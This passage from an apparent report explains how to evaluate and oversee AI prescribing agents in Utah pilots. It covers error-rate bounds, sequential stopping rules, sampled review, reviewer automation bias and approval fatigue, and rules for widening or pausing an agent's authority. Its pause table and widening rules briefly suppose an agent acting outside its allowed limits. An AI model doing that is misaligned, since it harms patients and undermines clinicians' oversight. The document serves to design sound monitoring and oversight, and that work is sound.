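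The state is also involving outsiders earlier than it did with Doctronic. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme. Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed agreements to test AI tools and report what they find. Intermountain expects up to 40% of today's health care providers to have retired by 2035, so it has a strong reason to want the tools to work. Because it has its own doctors and patients, it could also run the silent trial that Doctronic's agreement left out.

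## Calculate what the results prove

Doctronic's agent is due to move to its second stage after 250 patients and to its third after another 1,000. Even a perfect record in both stages would be far too little evidence to show that the serious error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the break-even rate in the earlier example. The calculation starts with the simple case in which each patient renews one prescription.

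### When there have been no serious errors

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and an error in one case doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. The chance that it handles one case without a serious error is 1 − p, so the chance that it handles n cases in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a true rate of 2% would get through 250 cases without a serious error only 0.6% of the time, so a clean record is strong evidence against a rate that high. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would do so 29% of the time, so a clean record is only weak evidence against that rate.

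Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. The paper limits the rule to samples of more than 30.

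After 250 clean cases the upper bound is 1.2%, or about 1 in 83. After 1,000 it is 0.3%, and after all 1,250 it is 0.24%. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the agent would need about 30,000 clean cases. Doctronic's agent had probably treated no more than 250 patients in its first seven months. At a rate of 250 every seven months, reaching 30,000 would take 70 years.

Nolla's acne pilot has even smaller stages. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients and reviews those for the next 400 after the AI issues them. If the doctor found no errors, the upper bounds on the error rate would be 3% for the first stage and 0.75% for the second. Those bounds are easier to accept because the pilot covers eight drugs that patients put on their skin, and Nolla's chief executive says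 the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

Utah had received no reports of serious incidents after three months of Doctronic's pilot. But doctors were approving every renewal, so this is evidence about the agent and the doctors together. The severity ratings of the disputed cases are better evidence about the agent, because they cover what it would have done alone.

### When there have been some errors

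The same method works when errors have occurred. The upper bound is then the error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many errors or fewer.

| Errors found | Upper bound after 250 cases | Upper bound after 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.47% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.63% | 63,000 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 0.91% | 92,000 |
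| 9 | 6.2% | 1.6% | 157,000 |

Legion's agent can pass its first 250 requests with up to four disagreements. Four would be an observed rate of 1.6%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. The agent may have up to nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests, and nine would be compatible with a true rate of 1.6%.

A pass mark can also fail an agent that is good enough or pass one that isn't. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 1% would fail Legion's first stage about 11% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time. If a company could start a new set of 250 after each failure, the 3% agent would have an even chance of passing within five attempts. So the rules need to cover what happens after a failure, and any report should include the failed attempts.

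### Proof and decisions

An upper bound can be far above the true rate. An agent with 250 clean cases may have a true rate of 1 in 50,000, and a clinic that insists on 30,000 clean cases could keep a good service from patients for years. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated belief and updates it with the results.

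The earlier example assumed a 20% chance that the agent was bad, making 1 excess serious error in 1,000 cases, and an 80% chance that it was good, making 1 in 50,000. If these are the agent's total error rates, a bad agent would make no serious errors in 250 cases 78% of the time, and a good one 99.5% of the time. A clean record over 250 cases therefore lowers the chance that the agent is bad only from 20% to 16%. After 1,250 clean cases, the chance is 7%. Since a good agent gains $16 a case and a bad one loses $180, delegation becomes worthwhile on average once the chance of a bad agent is below about 8%, which takes about 1,050 clean cases.

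That is far fewer than 30,000, but only because of the starting belief. Someone who initially thought the agent was equally likely to be good or bad would need about 2,500 clean cases. The company selling the agent will usually be more optimistic than the institution using it, so the institution should write down its starting belief and its reasons before the trial, and check whether a reasonable sceptic would reach the same decision.

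### Why agreement is not safety

These calculations apply to whatever the reviewers count. In Utah they count agreement, which can differ from safety in three ways.

Most disagreements are harmless, so an agent with 91% agreement may be safe, but one with 99% agreement is dangerous if the other 1% are overdoses.

Doctors also disagree with each other. Suppose two doctors who judge the same renewals independently agree on 93% of them. Even an agent that always gave the answer most doctors would give would agree with individual doctors only about 96% of the time on average. A score above 98% would probably mean that the reviewers were deferring to the agent. Before setting a pass mark, an institution should therefore measure how often its doctors agree when they cannot see each other's answers or the agent's.

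Finally, the reviewer may miss the same error as the agent. If reviewers catch only a share c of serious errors, the upper bound after n apparently clean cases is 3/(c × n) instead of 3/n. If they catch half, 250 cases give a bound of 2.4%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 60,000 cases. If neither the agent nor the reviewer can see a new diagnosis of kidney disease, c is zero for errors that depend on it, and reviewing more cases will not reveal them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists kidney disease among the facts that may be missing from the pharmacy records Doctronic's agent uses, along with a recent pregnancy and a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

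To find such errors, the clinic has to follow some patients and see what happened to them.

### Comparing the agent with doctors

An agent doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using, so a fairer test may be whether it is about as good as the current service. Many studies treat the two as equal if they find no statistically significant difference. This rewards small studies, because a trial with 20 patients will hardly ever find a difference.

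A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the agent. The institution first chooses a margin, the largest increase in the error rate it would accept. The agent passes only if the upper bound on the difference between its error rate and the doctors' is below that margin.

Suppose the agent and the doctors each handle 1,000 similar renewals. The agent makes 55 errors of any importance and the doctors make 50, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is:

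√(0.055 × 0.945/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/1,000) = 1.0 percentage points

The 95% upper bound is the difference plus 1.645 standard errors, or 2.1 points. The agent passes if the margin is 3 points but fails if it is 2.

Choosing a margin means deciding how many additional errors are acceptable in exchange for a cheaper or faster service, and the data can't settle that. A margin of 3 points allows up to 3,000 additional errors over 100,000 renewals. Someone who would otherwise go without medicine might gladly accept that, while someone with a good family doctor has little reason to. The choice also depends on who bears the errors and who keeps the savings. Patients and clinicians should help choose the margin before anyone sees the results, because otherwise the company can pick one that its agent meets.

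Narrower margins require larger trials. If both error rates are really 5%, a trial needs about 1,470 cases in each group for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 5,900 with a margin of 1 point. For serious errors, with a human rate of 1 in 2,000 and a margin of 1 in 10,000, it needs roughly 620,000 in each group.

Doctronic's agreement promises "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care but sets no margin for how far the two may differ. Utah also lacks a good human baseline. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that there is little precise national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal, and that the people who choose the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. Random assignment would solve the self-selection problem, as would a silent trial, because the agent and the doctors decide the same cases.

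### How much sampled review can detect

Once the agent reaches sampled review, the evidence accumulates much more slowly. Suppose it handles 1,000 renewals a month, makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, and doctors check a random 10%. The agent makes about one serious error a month, but the chance that the sample of 100 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

The reviewers would therefore see an error in only about one month in ten, even if they caught every error in their sample. There is a 30% chance that a whole year of samples would contain no errors, even though about 12 patients received unsafe prescriptions. With a 5% sample, the lowest share that Doctronic's agreement permits, they would see an error in about one month in 20.

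Sampling is better at finding large changes. If an update raised the serious error rate to 1 in 100, the first month's sample would have a 63% chance of containing an error, and three months of samples would have a 95% chance. But by then, about 30 patients would have received unsafe prescriptions. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous. This objection is strong for rare errors, because checks this sparse can miss them for a year.

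Doctors can find many more serious errors with the same amount of work if they focus on the riskiest cases. Suppose 60% of serious errors occur in the riskiest 5% of renewals, such as those for blood thinners. If doctors checked all 50 of these and a random 50 of the rest, they would find a serious error in nearly half of all months. The random checks are still necessary because the clinic may be wrong about which renewals are risky.

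### When to stop

A clinic that reviews its results every month needs a rule for acting on them. Without a rule, it may stop a good agent after one unlucky month or keep excusing a bad agent.

Suppose the clinic would be content with 1 serious error in 10,000 cases but would not accept 1 in 1,000. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, compares how well these two rates explain the results so far. If the clinic accepts about a 5% risk of each wrong conclusion, the test reduces to a running score:

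1. Start at zero.
2. Subtract 1 for every case that a doctor checks.
3. Add 2,560 for every serious error.
4. Pause the agent if the score reaches 3,270. End the trial in the agent's favour if it falls to −3,270.

The numbers come from comparing how likely each result is at the two rates. A serious error is ten times as likely at the higher rate, while a clean case is very slightly more likely at the lower rate. On a logarithmic scale, an error counts for ln(10), or about 2.3, toward the higher rate, and a clean case counts for about 0.0009 toward the lower rate, so one error offsets about 2,560 clean cases. Dividing ln(0.95/0.05) by 0.0009 gives the limits in clean cases.

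The agent would be paused after two serious errors in the first 1,850 cases or three in the first 4,410. An agent with no serious errors would need 3,270 cases to pass. Utah's first two stages total 1,250 cases, so under this rule an agent could be paused during them but could not pass. After 3,270 cases without a serious error, the upper bound on the agent's serious error rate would still be about 1 in 1,090. That result would fit the lower rate much better than the higher one, but it would not show that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

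After the trial, the clinic can keep the score running but never let it fall below zero, so that an old clean record cannot offset new errors. If doctors check all 1,000 cases a month, an agent that makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 cases would trigger a pause after about two months on average. An agent that makes one in every 10,000 cases would trigger a false alarm every five or six years. If doctors check only 10% of cases, the agent with the higher error rate would run for nearly two years and make about 20 serious errors before the pause.

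The score should not replace judgement. A clinic should investigate a single death at once, whatever the score.

### One record or many

A total can hide a group for which there is almost no evidence. If 250 clean renewals divide evenly among the nine classes of drug on Doctronic's list, each class has about 28, and the upper bound for each is about 10%. If only five of the patients take a blood thinner, the bound for blood thinners is 45%. (With so few cases the rule of three is too rough, so these figures use the exact formula.)

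*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a larger first stage with 250 renewals in each class. A clean record at that stage would give an upper bound of 1.2% for each class. To be 95% confident about all nine classes at once, the clinic would have to use 5.2/n instead of 3/n, which raises the bound to about 2.1%.

Building a separate record for each of the roughly 190 drugs would take far too long, so the clinic has to decide which cases it can combine. This depends on the cause of the error. If the agent misreads a photograph of a label, the fault could affect any drug, and the clinic can reasonably pool all renewals to estimate how often it happens. If the agent fails to ask about bleeding, the fault matters mainly for blood thinners, and 1,000 error-free renewals of allergy tablets are no evidence about it. A hierarchical model offers a compromise by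 partly pooling results for similar drugs, but somebody still has to decide which drugs are similar. The clinic also has to decide when it can combine results for patients of different ages, languages and conditions.

### Shared causes and updates

These formulas all assume that each case is a fresh, independent test of the same agent. Real cases often break this assumption, which usually makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

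Many of Doctronic's patients renew more than one prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare. If the agent misunderstands a patient's kidney problem, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. If each patient has m renewals, and errors for the same patient have a correlation of r, then n renewals provide roughly as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. With three renewals per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 renewals provide as much evidence as 500 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate after a clean record doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

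Some faults appear only under particular conditions. If the agent fails when pharmacy records arrive late, and they arrive late during only one week a year, a trial that misses that week will not reveal the fault, however many cases it includes. A longer trial is therefore better than a shorter one with the same number of cases.

Updates are a bigger problem. Doctronic's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy includes regularly updating the system's guidelines and safety settings and using clinical outcomes in its training. The 250th patient may therefore use a different version of the agent from the first. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may be able to make significant changes after adoption without the same scrutiny. If an agent handles 1,000 cases a month and changes every month, no version's own record will ever give a bound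 below 0.3%.

An institution can still use an agent's earlier record after a minor correction if it has reason to think the change leaves most of the agent's behaviour the same. It could check this by running the new version on a large set of old cases and examining every decision that differs. The simplest safeguard is to leave the agent unchanged during each stage. If the agent needs an urgent repair, the institution should decide how much of the earlier record still counts before it sees the new results.

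### What testing cannot prove

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered aircraft control software that must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate that rate by running the software and waiting.

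They also showed that a clean record justifies surprisingly little confidence about the future. Someone who starts with no strong opinion and then sees a system work without failure for some period should give only about even odds that it will do so for the same period again. For separate cases, if every error rate seems equally likely at the start, the chance that m more cases will be clean after n clean ones is:

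(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 250 clean renewals, the chance that the next 250 will also be clean is 50%, and the chance that all 1,000 in Doctronic's second stage will be clean is 20%. These figures rest on a starting assumption that is too pessimistic for most agents, because a good silent trial would already have made high error rates unlikely. Without such evidence, 250 clean cases are a weak basis for letting the agent handle 1,000 more patients without prior approval.

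A rate of 1 in 10,000 is a much less demanding standard than the one for aircraft. A large health service that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a week could collect 30,000 cases in three weeks, and reviewing them at the earlier example's $5 each would cost $150,000. Utah's difficulty is therefore mostly that it has too few cases, and several clinics that used the same frozen version could pool their results. But a standard of 1 in a million would take 3 million clean cases, and the developer would almost certainly have changed the model before they were collected.

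Other evidence can reduce the number of test cases an institution needs. If it knows that serious errors can arise in only 1 renewal in 20, it can test the agent on those renewals alone. An overall error rate of 1 in 10,000 then corresponds to 1 in 500 among the risky renewals, and showing that the agent meets it takes 1,500 cases without a serious error instead of 30,000. The smaller test is not enough if some serious errors come from cases that looked safe.

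A second check can help in a similar way. Suppose an agent has handled 3,000 cases without an error, which bounds its error rate at 1 in 1,000, and a separate checking system has caught all of 50 planted errors, which bounds its miss rate at about 6%. Multiplying the two gives a bound of about 1 in 17,000 for errors that get past both. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying cautious bounds makes the result even more cautious, so the true figure may well be lower. But the multiplication is valid only if the agent's errors are no harder to catch than the planted ones. If both systems rely on the same incomplete pharmacy record, they may fail on the same patient.

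Fixed limits provide the strongest evidence because they don't depend on how the model behaves. If the prescribing system rejects every opioid order, engineers can inspect and test that rule directly, without needing thousands of error-free cases to show that the agent won't renew an opioid prescription. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence such as good engineering practice could support claims of extreme reliability, since nobody knows how to convert it into an error rate. Such evidence can still support a more modest claim, especially when the engineering removes a whole kind of error instead of just making the agent seem more trustworthy.

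## Make human review effective

Any upper bound on an agent's error rate depends on the share of errors that its reviewers catch, and a clinic can't know that share without measuring it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, including 10 serious errors, and a reviewer has to approve each decision before it takes effect. If the reviewer catches 60% of the serious errors, four still take effect. The clinic's records show only the other six, so the agent appears to make serious errors in 0.6% of cases when the true rate is 1%. A less careful reviewer would make the agent look better still:

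| Share of serious errors caught | Errors in the records | Errors that take effect | Agent's apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0% |

A reviewer who approved everything would always agree with the agent, so the agent would pass both stages that Utah set for Legion. If the clinic then ended prior approval, all 10 errors would reach patients.

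### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can show automation bias without being lazy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes the bias to how people divide limited attention. A reviewer who has just seen 99 correct renewals has some reason to spend less effort on the hundredth, so a rare error gets very little scrutiny.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received correct recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

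The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians had over 12 minutes per case and had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but this did not fully protect them from its errors. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from help the second group did not get rather than from errors that misled it.

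Wrong advice can also do more damage after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

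Other reviewers have done much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. In only 12 of them, or 0.2%, did a pathologist abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so this happened in about 10% of the cases where it could have. Because results vary this much, a clinic can't rely on a catch rate from another study.

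Reviewers also miss errors because they lack the information needed to spot them. In Utah, for example, doctors employed by the company judged renewals from what the agent had collected. An explanation from the agent is a poor substitute for the patient's record. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

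### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how people respond to repeated approval requests. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

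An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the checker allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked from 89% to 89.6%. Anthropic was promoting the checker as a product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Judging a prescription is also a very different job from approving commands. Still, the study is a strong warning against assuming that an approval button provides much protection.

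In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe. Users may engage more with a plan than with its separate steps, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Many users eventually let agents act without approval, especially as they gain experience, which could reflect deserved trust, fatigue or both. Across its wider platform, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task has many steps, so people are less involved in the tasks where errors may be hardest to see.

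### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer does the work may gradually lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI assistance. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

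The main objection is that the study was observational, so the fall may have had another cause, such as a change in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients over the same period. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. That makes a problem at one hospital a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a change that affected all the centres.

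The study also tested how well doctors find growths themselves rather than how well they review an agent's decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about a doctor who approves renewals all day. But the possible loss of skill is serious enough to justify some regular practice without AI, which experts recommend, according to The Decoder. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

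In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He wrote that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably tell when to overrule an algorithm. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations and training do not solve the problem. Yet the promise of oversight makes officials and the public more willing to accept a system they would otherwise reject. When the system fails, its operators take the blame for a decision their superiors made.

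Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that police should stop using such a system rather than ask an officer to check its matches.

One reply is that oversight fails because of poor conditions, which institutions can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says that reviewers need the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. A reviewer who can block a prescription but sees only the agent's summary, is exhausted and fears losing a contract has the power but lacks the other three. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose assigning trained people to separate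 jobs, such as correcting individual outputs and watching for wider trends, and judging oversight by whether it reduces harm. They agree with Green that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control.

Anthropic instead argues that people should be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters, rather than approve every action. This approach suits programming, where tests often expose mistakes. Anthropic accepts that the shift to this approach may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Intervention also comes too late when an action takes effect at once and can't be reversed.

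Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot verify when deciding. A doctor can compare a renewed dose with the patient's record, so the first step of his argument is weaker for prescriptions. The second step still applies, because even a good reviewer can make an unsuitable agent seem acceptable. Green would keep people in decisions, but he wants institutions to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it and obtain public approval before they adopt it. His critics could accept the demand for evidence. To meet it, a clinic would have to test its reviewers as well as its agent.

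### A procedure for review

The reviewer should open the patient's record and decide before seeing the agent's answer. Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved people's use of algorithms, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Yet when the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians kept the correct one in only 8 of 23 cases.

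The clinic should therefore record the doctor's first decision and send any disagreement with the agent to a second reviewer. Deciding before seeing the agent's answer takes much of the time that the agent was supposed to save, so the clinic could require it only for the riskiest drugs and a random tenth of the rest. Those cases would also give doctors some practice and let the clinic measure how often they agree with the agent when they aren't deferring to it.

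Next, the clinic should plant known errors among the real cases. These errors should resemble the agent's likely mistakes, including some that a reviewer can find only in the full record. It is safest to copy old cases and replace the patients with invented ones, and the system must block any planted order from reaching a pharmacy. Reviewers should know that the clinic plants errors, but not when.

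Planting more errors makes the estimate of reviewers' catch rate more precise. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%. If they also caught six real errors, the total number of real errors could be anywhere from 7 to 17, and that range doesn't account for chance in how many real errors they caught. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%, and the estimated total to between 9 and 12. At 20 planted errors per 1,000 decisions, reaching 100 takes 5,000 decisions. Planting them more often might make reviewers unusually alert. Anthropic's experiment shows that this method can reveal poor review, but not that it improves review or prevents harm.

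Reviewers should be independent of the vendor, and their pay should not depend on what they approve. This advice is based on incentives, since none of these studies compared independent reviewers with a vendor's own. A hospital that expects to save money also has a stake in the result, so outsiders should recheck a sample of its decisions.

The clinic also needs to cap caseloads. Reviewing 1,000 renewals a week at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is too much for one full-time doctor. Anthropic's results suggest that long runs of approvals are dangerous, but people who worked through more requests may have differed in other ways. The results also come from software commands, which are a poor guide to the right limit for doctors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of oversight work overlooked. Until better evidence exists, a clinic can set its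 cap by tracking how often reviewers catch planted errors. If the catch rate drops after 40 cases, sessions should end before that point. A school whose tutors approve AI messages could do the same.

Finally, the clinic should count overrides and have a second clinician review each one without knowing which decision was the agent's. A low override rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer is inattentive, and the planted errors help distinguish the two. A high rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. Green cites evidence that American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended release, which increased detention. In the opening example, a reviewer who wrongly rejected 3% of the 990 sound decisions would delay treatment for about 30 patients while stopping six serious errors.

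Warnings from a separate system may help reviewers decide what to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating generated by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, a green light on a wrong answer could mislead a doctor, much as the apparently supportive sources did in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

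If reviewers still miss too many planted errors, the clinic should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It can use fixed rules to block the errors they miss, give the agent a narrower task, or return the decision to a doctor.

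## Widen, pause or withdraw authority, and settle who answers for harm

Once a clinic has counted an agent's errors and measured how many of them its reviewers miss, it has to decide whether the agent should do more, less or the same. It should write the rules for that decision before it sees any results. By the time the results are in, staff will be used to the help and the vendor will be hoping for a larger contract, so almost any record may look good enough.

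### Rules for widening

A rule for widening should name the next action or group of people, the evidence required, who decides and when the permission ends. A clinic might write:

- **Next permission.** The agent may send renewals of ten blood pressure drugs without prior approval, for adults under 75 with no kidney disease. A doctor reviews each renewal within a day.
- **Evidence.** Independent doctors have reviewed 1,500 renewals in this group without finding a serious error, and have caught at least 80% of planted errors. The agent has not tried to exceed its limits.
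- **Who decides.** A doctor, a pharmacist and a patient representative, none of whom works for the vendor or runs the project.
- **Expiry.** The permission ends after six months. Unless the same people renew it, the agent returns to prior approval.

If reviewers catch 80% of serious errors and find none in 1,500 cases, the upper bound on the agent's serious error rate is 0.25%, or 1 in 400. That is too high to justify letting the agent work unreviewed, so the rule still requires a doctor to check every case.

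The clinic has to choose the group in advance because it is easy to find one afterwards that did well by chance. Suppose doctors would disagree with 3% of an agent's renewals in each of nine drug classes, and they review 100 renewals per class. There is about a 35% chance that at least one class will show no disagreements. If the clinic then widened the agent's authority in that "best" class, it would be basing the decision on luck.

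Utah has changed Doctronic's rule in this direction. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to retrospective review separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. This explains why the signed agreement and some press reports gave different numbers. The office has also removed flecainide and butalbital (a sedative used in headache tablets) from the list. The published change still sets only a number of prescriptions and no pass mark.

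For newer pilots that diagnose and treat, such as Nolla's for acne, the office describes a requirement of at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops. The second requirement may be weak if few of the patients have a condition that should stop the agent. With only ten such patients, an agent could catch all of them and still miss a quarter of such patients in future. Testers could add invented patients with these conditions.

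The office says that continuing an agreement past its expiry date is a new decision, not an automatic renewal. The rules for extensions have to be consistent, but Doctronic's agreement allows one while the office's general guidance allows two. An institution should start its review well before the expiry date so that a delayed review doesn't interrupt a good service.

### Why success on one task is weak evidence for another

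Suppose 95% of patients who ask for a renewal should get it, because most people who have taken a drug for years can safely continue. An agent that approved every request would be right 95% of the time. If the clinic then let it start new drugs, and only 60% of the patients who asked for one should have it, approving every request would be wrong 40% of the time. The clinic would have seen little sign of this in the agent's renewal record, because a doctor had already decided that those patients needed the drug.

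Some evidence carries over to a new task, such as a good record of reading pill labels. The clinic can list the new task's steps, identify those the agent has already done under the same conditions, and focus its testing on the others. It should also test the whole task from start to finish, since an agent can do each step well and still pass the wrong information from one step to the next.

A new group of patients can be as big a change as a new task. An agent that has renewed prescriptions for healthy 40-year-olds has handled few of the drug interactions common among 80-year-olds who take ten medications.

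### When the model, instructions, tools or users change

An agent's record can become outdated when its users change, as well as when the vendor updates the agent. A clinic that starts advertising in Spanish, for example, will have different patients using the same software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a detailed procedure for planned changes. Manufacturers generally need new authorisation before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how they can get certain changes to AI devices authorised in advance. The plan has three parts:

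1. The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The manufacturer can then make a listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If a change misses its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the manufacturer should record the failure and abandon the change. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same three parts in its summary of the August 2025 edition and notes that any departure from the plan still requires a new submission.

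One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to offer this feature, because the plan had no method for testing predictions.

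The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Suppose an update passes if it misses at most one percentage point more emergencies than the version before it. After ten updates, the device could miss ten percentage points more than the original, even though every update passed. Comparing it with the original would reveal the decline.

Change control plans suit language-model agents less well. The FDA advises manufacturers to list a limited number of specific changes that they can verify, but a new underlying model may alter how an agent handles every case. The guidance is also non-binding and covers only medical devices. A bank or school could still put similar terms in its contract, including advance notice of every change and the right to go back to the previous version.

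For the prescribing agent, reasonable rules might be:

| Change | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|
| New opening hours or a spelling correction | It stays at its stage after a short set of standard tests |
| A reworded clinical question or escalation rule | Back one stage for the cases affected, after a replay of old cases |
| A new underlying model | Back to a silent trial, then prior approval |
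| A new tool or wider access | Hostile testing, then prior approval for any action the tool makes possible |
| A new language or group of patients | Prior approval for that group |
| A new task, such as starting a drug | Back to the beginning for that task |

Returning to a silent trial for every new model is expensive and may delay a version that is safer than the old one. If the old version has a dangerous fault, the clinic should require prior approval for both versions instead of leaving the old one running as it is while it tests the new one.

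### When to pause

Rules for pausing an agent work best if the institution writes them in advance, because a manager deciding during an incident will be under pressure to keep the service going.

| Trigger | Immediate action | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| One death or other grave harm that the agent may have caused | Stop the action involved, save the logs and contact patients who had similar decisions | Independent investigators find the cause, and the corrected agent passes tests based on the incident |
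| A rising override rate | Return the affected cases to prior approval | The clinic finds out whether the agent, the patients or the reviewers changed, and the rate returns to its agreed range |
| Any action outside the limits | Revoke the agent's access and check what else it did | Engineers block the route, and an outside tester fails to reopen it |
| An unannounced update | Restore the earlier version, or require prior approval | The vendor explains the change, and the new version passes the tests for that type of change |

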